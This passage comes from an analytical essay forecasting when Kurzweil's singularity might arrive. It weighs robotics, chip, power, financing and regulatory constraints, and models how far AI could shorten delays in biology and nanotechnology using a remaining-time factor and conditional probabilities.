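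Crashes don't explain the slow growth. Fortune reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the mileage is large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Deaths are harder to judge because human drivers would have been involved in only about three over the same distance, based on the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles.

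Rare situations cause more trouble. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which didn't yet have a fix. A human driver would probably have understood what the patrol cars were doing. Even if driverless cars drive better than people on average, they can still lose permission to drive because of mistakes that people rarely make.

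Waymo took seventeen years to get from its first prototypes to half a million weekly rides. If humanoids follow the same path from their first factory trials around 2024, they will reach a similar stage in about 2041. They could get there faster, because they start with much better AI and dropping a plate is less dangerous than missing a red light. They could also take longer, because driving is a single task on marked roads, with only a steering wheel and two pedals to control. The late 2030s seems a reasonable median estimate for when a robot will be able to do most household and factory work at a competitive cost, with a range from about 2031 to 2055. Kurzweil's merger doesn't directly require humanoids, so this delay affects his date less than the name "robotics" suggests.

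### What could slow AI down

AI also depends on physical supplies, and one of them is already growing more slowly. Epoch AI puts yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold at 2.5-fold, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the 2023 rate, a hundredfold increase would take 2.6 years. At the current rate it takes five, and if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than eleven.

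The slowdown hasn't yet reached AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of existing chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to the work. METR saw no evidence of a major shortage of chips, data or ideas that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. If chips did become the limit, rental prices for older ones would rise, and AI companies would ration access to their best models. Research would slow too, because staff with excellent AI assistants would have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

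A shortage of electricity could slow the growth in chips. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the LEAP panel's median expert expects the world's largest data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, to reach a total of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or about 17% growth a year. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, each quarter's new chips would supply 39 times as much computing after four years. Even with the 40% yearly improvement in energy efficiency that Epoch AI has measured, those chips would need about ten times as much electricity as today's. Either the experts' forecast is too low, or chip growth will slow well before 2030. The clearest sign of a power shortage would be finished chips sitting in storage, a problem that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was already describing in late 2025.

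Investors have become more nervous about paying for AI. An index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. Reuters reported that the Bank of England had warned that AI financing was increasingly circular, which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others.

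However, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Based on data from the first months of 2026, it was on course for eightfold growth that year. If growth continues near that pace, companies can pay for much of their computing from sales. If it slows while borrowing gets more expensive, they will cut their spending plans first and chip orders next. Data centres take a year or more to build, so the effect on new models might not appear until 2028. Falling share prices are therefore an early warning at best, and investors have often been wrong about technologies that later succeeded.

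Export controls mainly affect who builds human-level AI first. Since November 19, 2026 the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. Comparisons of Chinese and American models would then show a growing gap. But the best Chinese models are already some months behind, so the controls would hardly change when someone first builds human-level AI. They could even bring that date forward slightly if they left more chips for American companies.

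Political decisions could cause a much longer delay. In July 2026, more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies could pace themselves safely.

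By early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, but none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but Transformer reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. Even a bill passed in early 2027 might therefore come too late to affect the earliest forecasts.

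A slowdown could also be hard to recognise from outside. If the law restricted only releases, public models would stop improving while companies kept training better ones internally. If it restricted training, the internal models would stall too. To tell whether AI had slowed, inspectors would need access to company data for measurements like METR's at Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts, so a real-world date has to account for them separately. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2030 if development goes as fast as possible. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of a US–China agreement at 5–20%. If such an agreement would certainly delay human-level AI beyond 2030, her overall chance for that year falls to 40–47.5%. At the 20% end, her median moves to the year in which her original forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5%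 = 50%. That could easily be several years later, since the cumulative probability in such forecasts rises slowly after the most likely year.

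## Estimating how far AI can shorten delays in other fields

If AI matches top experts around 2030, it will have about fifteen years to help finish the work that Kurzweil's merger needs by 2045. Without that help, brain nanobots and longevity escape velocity both have median dates around 2100. The argument over 2045 is therefore mostly about how much early AI can speed up progress in other fields.

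Economists have a similar disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and accurate forecasters for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The experts disagreed much more about what highly capable AI would do to the US economy than about how fast AI would improve. Even if AI outdid people at many mental and physical tasks, they expected the economy to grow by only about 4% a year, which is fast for a rich country but far slower than a singularity would imply.

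### The compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known optimistic case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to do. He expects that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that people alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. This progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century", includes doubling the human lifespan to 150.

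Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks that with far more talent, such discoveries could come ten times as fast, and researchers could pursue many at once.

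CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks, though. Biologists worked out what it does in bacteria only in the 2000s, when they had sequenced enough viruses to recognise pieces of viral DNA in it. Even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had to wait for that data, which accounts for part of the 25-year delay.

Amodei accepts that such waits exist. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

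- Cells, animals, machines and people react at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethics restrict what researchers may do, especially to patients.
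- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Because of the first limit, he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. But he expects AI to find ways around many of the other limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests good enough to replace some animal experiments.

He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators cleared Covid-19 vaccines in about nine months, and he considers a year per drug realistic for treatments that work very well. But the vaccine trials finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus that a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups appeared within months. Researchers testing an anti-ageing drug have to wait for people to age, and Amodei admits that medicine might double the human lifespan within the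 five to ten years he forecasts without anyone being able to tell.

Amodei expects better brain implants, but he thinks copying a mind into a computer, one of Kurzweil's goals, would probably take longer than the ten years his forecast covers.

### From better research to more factories

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, reaches a similar conclusion for technology in general. Its model assumes diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. In the model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI increases effort 10-million-fold, which gives more than 300 years of progress. Effort therefore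 grows about 17,000 times as much as in the first case, but progress only about triples.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that experiments and equipment will hold researchers back, and they allow for this by requiring ten times more mental effort. That adjustment is questionable because more thinking can help a team choose a better experiment, but it can't make a year-long experiment finish in a month.

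Their other replies are stronger. With so much labour available, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so the world could have its century of progress even if medicine made none. This may be true, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, because his forecast needs specific technologies such as brain implants, and extra progress in mathematics can't replace them.

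Forethought expects an "industrial explosion" to follow. Once AI can control skilled robots, those robots can build more robots, factories and power plants without waiting for human workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government figures on what industries buy from one another to estimate that fully automated production would double roughly every year. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs self-reproducing factories, and finally builds things atom by atom.

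Molecular manufacturing therefore comes last in their sequence. If robots can't do most factory work until the late 2030s, production would double every year for perhaps seven years before 2045. That would still increase it 128-fold, enough to give every laboratory far more equipment. But the whole argument depends on robots, which are well behind AI.

### Why AI might spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan says its transformative effects will unfold "over decades". They divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Electric motors did little for factories until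 owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

The last stage is the hardest to speed up. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. Even easy changes take time. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models for nearly a year after the first ones came out, until OpenAI had the software choose the model automatically. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor also studied hospital software for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that the software often failed in real use.

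They reply to Amodei and Forethought that these obstacles lie outside AI, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. In 2025 they also thought developers were nowhere near AI that improves itself. That view looks much less likely to be right now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that a slow start doesn't make it continuous with earlier technologies. Amodei had already argued more narrowly in his essay that medicine is unusual because doctors and patients generally use a new drug once regulators approve it. He is probably right about cures for serious diseases, but healthy people may be much slower to accept a billion devices in their brains.

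Slow adoption mostly delays the use of a technology, not its invention. Engineers could have working nanobots in 2040 that most people don't want until 2060. But Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, also question whether AI will speed up invention. Universities reward researchers for publishing a lot, and the number of papers has grown much faster than the number of breakthroughs. AI makes papers easier to produce, including bad ones that other scientists have to read and check.

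### Quiggin's gap and the price of computing

The economist John Quiggin raised a related problem two decades earlier in *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005). Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. In that time he could have downloaded shelves of other books for a few cents. Computing and communications had improved enormously, while transport and much else had hardly changed. He thought people who worked with computers all day mistook their own field for the whole economy.

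In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in October because he thought it anticipated nearly all the current claims about AI. His description of nanotechnology is still accurate. He had complained that chipmakers' ordinary work was hiding the lack of progress in building things atom by atom.

Kurzweil's side argues that nanotechnology and AI will make the gap irrelevant. For example, nobody needs faster ships to deliver a book if machines can assemble it on the spot. Quiggin found this unconvincing, and it is circular as a defence of the date because it relies on the delayed technologies to explain why their delay doesn't matter. Forethought's idea of an industrial explosion is a better reply. If AI can run robots, physical work will start to improve at a pace closer to that of computing.

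Quiggin thought the outcome would depend on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about three times as much computing and spend about a third as much on it. Computing becomes nearly free, and the rest of the economy continues as usual. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32 times as much and spend about three times as much. Computing then makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth accelerates. The economy keeps growing at its usual pace only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which economists call a knife-edge.

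Quiggin suggested one reason the elasticity might stay near 1: in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires many times more computing than the last. He called such problems "polynomial" in complexity, but accepted a reader's correction that exponentially cheaper computing would easily overcome polynomial difficulty. His argument depends on problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, and weather forecasting is a fair example.

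Recent AI sales point to an elasticity above 1. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, while the price of a given level of performance fell roughly tenfold. Customers therefore bought the equivalent of 47 times as much, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7. This estimate is too high, because AI also gained new abilities, so people would have bought more even at the old price. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, cited signs in November that spending was levelling off. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, but added that nobody could be sure.

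### The remaining-time factor

Both sides accept that AI will do some work much faster and some hardly faster at all. They disagree about the proportions, which a simple formula can express. Let p be the share of the remaining development time that AI can speed up, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. The remaining-time factor is:

f = (1 − p) + p/s

Suppose a technology still needs 20 years of work when capable AI arrives. If AI makes 70% of that work ten times faster, those 14 years shrink to 1.4 and the other six don't change. The total is 7.4 years, so f is 7.4/20, or 0.37.

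| Share AI can speed up (p) | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

If AI can speed up a share p of the work, then f, the fraction of the delay that remains, can't fall below 1 − p, however clever the AI is. At p = 0.4, doing that share instantly instead of ten times faster cuts less than one year from a twenty-year delay. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 cuts more than five years. The date of the merger therefore depends more on how much of the work AI can speed up than on how intelligent AI becomes.

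Amodei's forecast that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten amounts to f = 0.1. For that, AI must speed up at least 90% of the work, and 90% is enough only if AI does that part instantly. If AI makes work only ten times faster, it must speed up all of the work, including the experiments.

Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. Duraisamy expects large gains where success is easy to check and very small ones where a physical process limits the speed of research. In his own field, turbulence, researchers don't always agree on what would count as progress, so they can't easily train AI to make it.

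Economists get similar results for whole economies. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a calculation by the growth economist Charles Jones. He finds that because mental work accounts for about a third of economic output, automating all of it with unlimited productivity would raise output by only 50%. The formula gives the same answer, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

The formula may be too strict in assuming that nothing can replace a slow step. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), by a different economist, Benjamin Jones, adds a third quantity for how severe the bottlenecks are. His model measures progress per dollar, and money saved on thinking can be spent on the slower tasks. With the most severe bottlenecks, p = 0.7 and s = 10 give the same 0.37. With milder ones (−1 on his scale, where minus infinity is the most severe), the factor falls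 to 0.27. Money can pay for more microscopes or for recruiting patients at more hospitals, but measuring a patient's five-year survival still takes five years.

### Time saved in laboratories so far

The largest measured savings come from self-driving laboratories, where software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes seven that Sargent and colleagues built. One of them, which also drew on chemists' knowledge, took five weeks to find a record-breaking catalyst for making propylene, a raw material for plastics. The researchers estimated that ordinary methods would have taken 60 weeks.

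That is twelve times faster, but nobody ran the 60-week search for comparison. The search is also only one step in bringing a new catalyst into a factory. If the whole process takes five years, saving 55 weeks shortens it by about a fifth.

Some automation saves more of people's time than calendar time. *Infrastructure First* (2026) cites an autonomous laboratory that produced more than two target materials a day with very little human help, and notes that a person typically manages only a few experiments a day. The chemistry doesn't go much faster, but the robots work at night and one person can look after many of them. Such a lab still shortens a project if its experiments can run side by side, but much less if each one depends on the last.

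Faster AI can also just lengthen the queue for experiments if laboratories can't keep up. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that AI agents can now handle most research work apart from the experiments, and that people still usually decide whether a proposed experiment is feasible and worth doing. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) found that existing automated laboratories lose time to rigid queues, machine warm-up, and repeating steps that could be run once for several experiments. Better scheduling could remove much of this waste, so that lost time belongs in p.

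Sometimes using AI isn't worth the risk. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) reports interviews with scientists who do physical work. One had performed brain surgery on a rat that he had spent months training, and the first such operation took about 16 hours. He didn't want to ask AI for advice halfway through, because one mistake could kill the animal. Suppose a good answer saves him an hour and a bad one destroys three months of work, or about 480 hours. Asking then saves time on average only if fewer than about one answer in 480 is fatally wrong. Scientists who share scarce time on national laser facilities worried about errors for the same reason.

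The drug company Capable built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, attributes its faster studies to these changes and not to AI. But the case also supports Amodei a little. Investors paid for the animal facility because they believed in AI drug discovery, and it removed delays that AI could not have removed itself.

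Protein research is the clearest case so far of AI greatly speeding up one step without shortening drug development as a whole. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, work that Forethought compares to millions of researcher-years in the laboratory. Yet clinical trials were no faster in 2025 than in 2023. Most drugs that reached the market by 2025 had entered trials before AlphaFold existed, so it may still help later ones. It can help mainly by improving the choice of drugs, because knowing a protein's shape doesn't make patients respond sooner.

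*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could find suitable patients for clinical trials by reading their health records. The idea is sensible, but recruitment slowed in 2025, so either few trials use such software or something else is slowing recruitment.

### Waiting for cells, animals and patients

In biology, p depends on how much of the remaining time researchers spend waiting for living things. Cells take days to grow, animal studies take months, and trials in people take years. Suppose a drug needs three years of laboratory work and ten years of trials and review. Suppose also that AI can speed up 70% of the laboratory time by designing molecules and analysing results, but only 30% of the trial and review time, mainly recruitment, paperwork and gaps between trials. Then p is (2.1 + 3) ÷ 13 ≈ 0.4. With s = 10, f is about 0.65, and the drug takes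 about eight and a half years instead of thirteen. If AI could speed up 60% of the trial and review time, f would fall to 0.44.

AI could save more time by preventing failures. When a drug fails, researchers often have to start again with a better idea. If a disease would otherwise need three full attempts in a row and AI reduces that to two, the factor drops from 0.65 to 0.43. To reach Amodei's 0.1 this way, one attempt would have to replace six or seven. He does expect AI to choose much better treatments, but drugs developed with AI at small companies have so far done no better than others in Phase II. Those drugs came from much weaker AI than he has in mind, so their results are a reason to be cautious about his estimate but don't refute it.

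Ageing is the hardest case because its trials take the longest to show a result. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would shorten those trials. But researchers first have to follow people long enough to confirm that the marker predicts how long they live. Stored blood samples from older studies would shorten that wait.

For longevity medicine as a whole, p = 0.4 and f = 0.64 seem reasonable central values. A good marker and fewer failed attempts could lower f to about 0.3, while strict regulators or an unexpectedly complicated ageing process could keep it above 0.8.

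### Building and testing instruments

Molecular manufacturing doesn't have to wait for patients, so AI should be able to speed up more of the work. Much of that work is designing molecules to serve as tools, predicting their reactions and reading microscope images. CBN Nano Technologies, for example, had to redesign its silicon-removing tool to make it reliable. AI could screen thousands of such designs and reject most before a chemist made any.

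But somebody still has to make the promising candidates and test them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that a simulation can rule out many candidates, which makes each hour on an instrument more valuable, but that its accuracy depends on real-world measurements. Few measurements exist for rare reactions on a particular surface. Each microscope also needs a very good vacuum, which takes days to prepare, and most of the work so far has required extreme cold. If the next tool needs a new kind of microscope, its builders have to order parts, assemble it and troubleshoot it.

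A laboratory can speed up its work by running a hundred microscopes at once, but studying a hundred patients doesn't make them age faster. For molecular manufacturing, p = 0.7 is therefore a reasonable central value, which gives f = 0.37. The evidence is thinner than in biology because nobody has measured how much AI shortens this kind of work. The value of p could be as low as 0.4 if building instruments takes up most of the time, or as high as 0.85 if robots can build them, which would lower f to about 0.24.

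Brain nanobots combine both kinds of delay. From 2030 to the unaided median of 2100 is 70 years. If the last ten are human trials, of which AI can speed up 30%, and the other 60 are engineering, of which it can speed up 70%, the combined factor is:

(60 × 0.37 + 10 × 0.73) ÷ 70 ≈ 0.42

The factor applies only if nanobots would eventually work and people would want them. It leaves out the 25% chance that they never arrive, which AI might reduce by finding a better design.

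## Working out how much one delay moves the date

How much a delay moves the date depends on how the singularity is defined. If it requires only superhuman AI, brain nanobots could arrive thirty years late without moving the date. If it also requires people to merge with their machines, the same delay could move the date by decades.

### What has to have happened

Vinge's definition is the least demanding. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and expected other advances without it to produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require other technologies either. On either definition, the singularity arrives when superhuman AI does, even if genetics and nanotechnology are delayed.

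Vinge listed three routes besides AI. Computer networks might "wake up" along with their users, people might connect to computers so closely that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Any one of the four routes would be enough, so the first to succeed would set the date of his singularity. He thought extending human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI from nothing, because people already have the hardest parts. Since then, AI has advanced much faster than brain interfaces.

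In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that each of the three revolutions "underpins the Singularity", and described a world without illness or hunger in which people live as long as they choose. Taken literally, that world needs all three technologies, so it would arrive only when the last of them does. But the essay's mid-2040s date is only for when machine intelligence vastly exceeds biological intelligence.

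Kurzweil more recently defined the singularity as humans merging with AI, which requires AI and a link to the brain, but not gene therapy or longer lives. Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book, treats cheap food and 3D-printed houses separately from the 2045 singularity.

| What has to happen | Who defines it this way | Date |
|---|---|---|
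| Superhuman intelligence | Good, Vinge | when AI arrives, unless another route is faster |
| People merge with AI | Kurzweil since 2024 | the later of AI and the brain link |
| All three revolutions | Kurzweil in 2006, taken literally | the latest of the three |

The brain link could be an implant or a set of nanoparticles instead of a nanobot. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company is still experimenting on mice and that the cap on display didn't work. The link arrives when the first good enough candidate does, so a delay in nanobots matters less if one of the alternatives can replace them.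 Nobody has shown that either can carry nearly as much information as a millionfold gain in intelligence would need.

### The delay rule

Let A be the year capable AI arrives and U the unaided date of another technology, with U later than A. When AI arrives, U − A years of work remain. The remaining-time factor f is the share of that time still needed with AI's help, so:

arrival = A + f(U − A) = (1 − f)A + fU

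A delay of D years in the technology itself moves its arrival by fD years, because AI shortens the extra work too. A delay of D years in AI moves the arrival by only (1 − f)D years, because researchers keep working in the meantime. Each year of their unaided work replaces work that would have taken f years with AI, so the net delay is 1 − f years. When f is below 0.5, a year's delay in AI moves the arrival more than a year's delay in the technology.

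The following dates are illustrative. Suppose AI arrives in 2032, and the unaided dates are 2055 for genetics and 2075 for nanotechnology.

| Case | Genetics arrives | Nanotechnology arrives |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.37 | 2041 | 2048 |
| f = 0.64 | 2047 | 2060 |
| f = 0.37, nanotechnology set back ten more years | 2041 | 2052 |
| f = 0.64, same setback | 2047 | 2066 |
| f = 0.37, AI ten years late | 2047 | 2054 |
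| f = 0.64, AI ten years late | 2050 | 2063 |

The further ten-year setback in nanotechnology adds 3.7 years at f = 0.37 and 6.4 years at f = 0.64. Under the 2006 definition, it delays the singularity by the same amount, because nanotechnology arrives last in every row. In the first two rows, genetics could slip by up to twenty unaided years without changing the singularity date, a margin that project managers call slack.

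The slack can nearly disappear if AI helps one field more than another. If f is 0.64 for genetics and 0.37 for nanotechnology, genetics arrives in late 2046 and nanotechnology in late 2047, although their unaided dates are twenty years apart. A ten-year setback in genetics would then delay genetics by 6.4 years and the singularity by 5.2, because genetics has only 1.2 years of slack.

By this rule, Kurzweil was consistent when he told Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test early but kept the 2045 date. If AI came three years early and f were 0.37, nanotechnology would arrive about two years sooner, which hardly matters for a date he gives as "around 2045".

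His larger problem is the late arrival of nanobots. If AI arrives in 2030, the unaided date for brain nanobots is 2100 and f is 0.42, they arrive in about 2059. For them to arrive by 2045, f would have to be 0.21 or lower, which requires AI to speed up at least 79% of the remaining work. With Amodei's f of 0.1, they would arrive in 2037.

### Where the rule fails

The rule doesn't help with an impossible technology, because its unaided delay is infinite and any fraction of that is still infinite. If all three revolutions are necessary, one impossible technology means the singularity never comes. A forecaster who gives nanobots a 25% chance of never arriving has to keep that 25% separate, because an average of dates can't include "never".

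The factor also changes over time. AI will keep improving after 2032, and robots may take over much of the laboratory work later. Suppose f is 0.64 for the first ten years and 0.37 after that. In the nanotechnology example, researchers complete 15.6 of the remaining 43 years of work in the first decade. The other 27.4 years of work take about ten more years, so nanotechnology arrives in 2052, between the table's dates of 2048 and 2060.

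The delay also depends on the kind of work a setback adds. If engineers have to redesign a nanobot, AI can do much of the thinking, and ten more years of work might move the date by 3.7 years. If the problem appears in human trials, where AI can speed up perhaps 30% of the work, the same ten years would move it by 7.3. Late setbacks therefore tend to move the date more, since trials come at the end.

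AI's help also builds up over several years. If AI made nanotechnology research 20% faster between 2027 and 2032, researchers would finish six years' work in five. That extra year of work would bring the arrival forward by only four to eight months, so assuming that AI starts helping in 2032 is a reasonable approximation unless early AI helps much more than this.

Shared causes of delay are more serious. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give several, including war, regulation, pandemics and economic depression. They consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan the most likely cause of a long delay, because the Taiwanese company TSMC made all the advanced AI chips at the time. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, assuming the world is otherwise on course for transformative AGI. A war like that could also cut off the chips that brain implants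 and automated laboratories need.

If a war delays both AI and the unaided work on nanotechnology by five years, nanotechnology arrives the full five years later, because the shares of the delay that come through AI (1 − f) and through the unaided work (f) add up to 1. At f = 0.37, a forecaster who counted only the AI delay would expect nanotechnology to arrive 3.2 years later. The war would probably delay genetics as well, so slack in one field would no longer keep the overall date from moving.

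### The chance of all three by 2045

Single dates don't show how uncertain each technology is, so it helps to repeat the exercise with probabilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chances by 2045 are 85% for AI, 35% for genetics and 10% for nanotechnology. The genetics figure is a compromise because gene-based treatments for common diseases will probably be routine by then, but longevity escape velocity probably won't have arrived.

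If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.10, or 3%. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (0.15 × 0.65 × 0.90), or 91%.

The three technologies aren't independent, because AI speeds up genetics and nanotechnology. A better calculation uses the chance of each step given the ones before it. Suppose nanotechnology has a 12% chance if AI arrives by 2045 and practically none otherwise, which keeps its overall chance at about 10%. If both arrive, AI must have sped up laboratory work a great deal, so genetics has probably done well too, say with a 70% chance. The chance of all three is then 0.85 × 0.12 × 0.70, or about 7%, more than twice the figure that assumes independence.

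The chance that at least one technology arrives also falls, because if AI fails to arrive, the others probably will too. If genetics has a 7% chance of arriving without AI, the chance that at least one arrives is 86%.

| How the technologies are related | All three by 2045 | At least one by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one makes the others as unlikely as possible | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 3% | 91% |
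| AI helps the other two, as above | 7% | 86% |
| Linked as closely as possible | 10% | 85% |

The chance of all three can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so 10% is the limit however closely they are linked. The merger needs only AI and nanotechnology. Its chance is 8.5% if they are independent and about 10% if nanobots never come without AI. If superhuman AI is enough, the chance is 85%. The definition matters far more here than any assumption about dependence.

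"At least one" matches neither of Kurzweil's definitions, and nobody would call better gene therapy alone a singularity. The "at least one" condition does resemble Vinge's reasoning, since he saw the existence of several routes to superhuman intelligence as another reason to expect it. If each of his four routes had a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed is 76%. But Vinge noted that three of the four depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 51%.

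### Ten stages and a chance of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest asked how likely AGI was by 2043, meaning AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean that such AI must already be in large-scale use by then, and called it transformative AGI. They divided its arrival into ten stages, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiplied the ten estimates together.

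| Stage | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | not an issue |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 90% |
| Warnings from AI itself don't stop it | 90% | 95% |
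| War doesn't stop it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't stop it | 95% | 98% |
| **All stages** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The usual objection is that this commits the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes Yudkowsky's main complaint, that people fail to imagine a world where all the earlier stages have succeeded. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump six hurdles on the way to the Republican nomination, each with a 50% chance, and put his overall chance at about 2%. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so he has a better than 50% chance of clearing the sixth.

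Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny making it. They say their figures for chips and electricity already assume that companies are building factories and power plants far faster than today. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation, because governments would be more likely to act as AGI got closer. Another common error is to ignore alternative paths to the same result, but they say their stages are general enough to cover most of those paths. As a check, they repeated the calculation for 2100 and got a probability of 41%.

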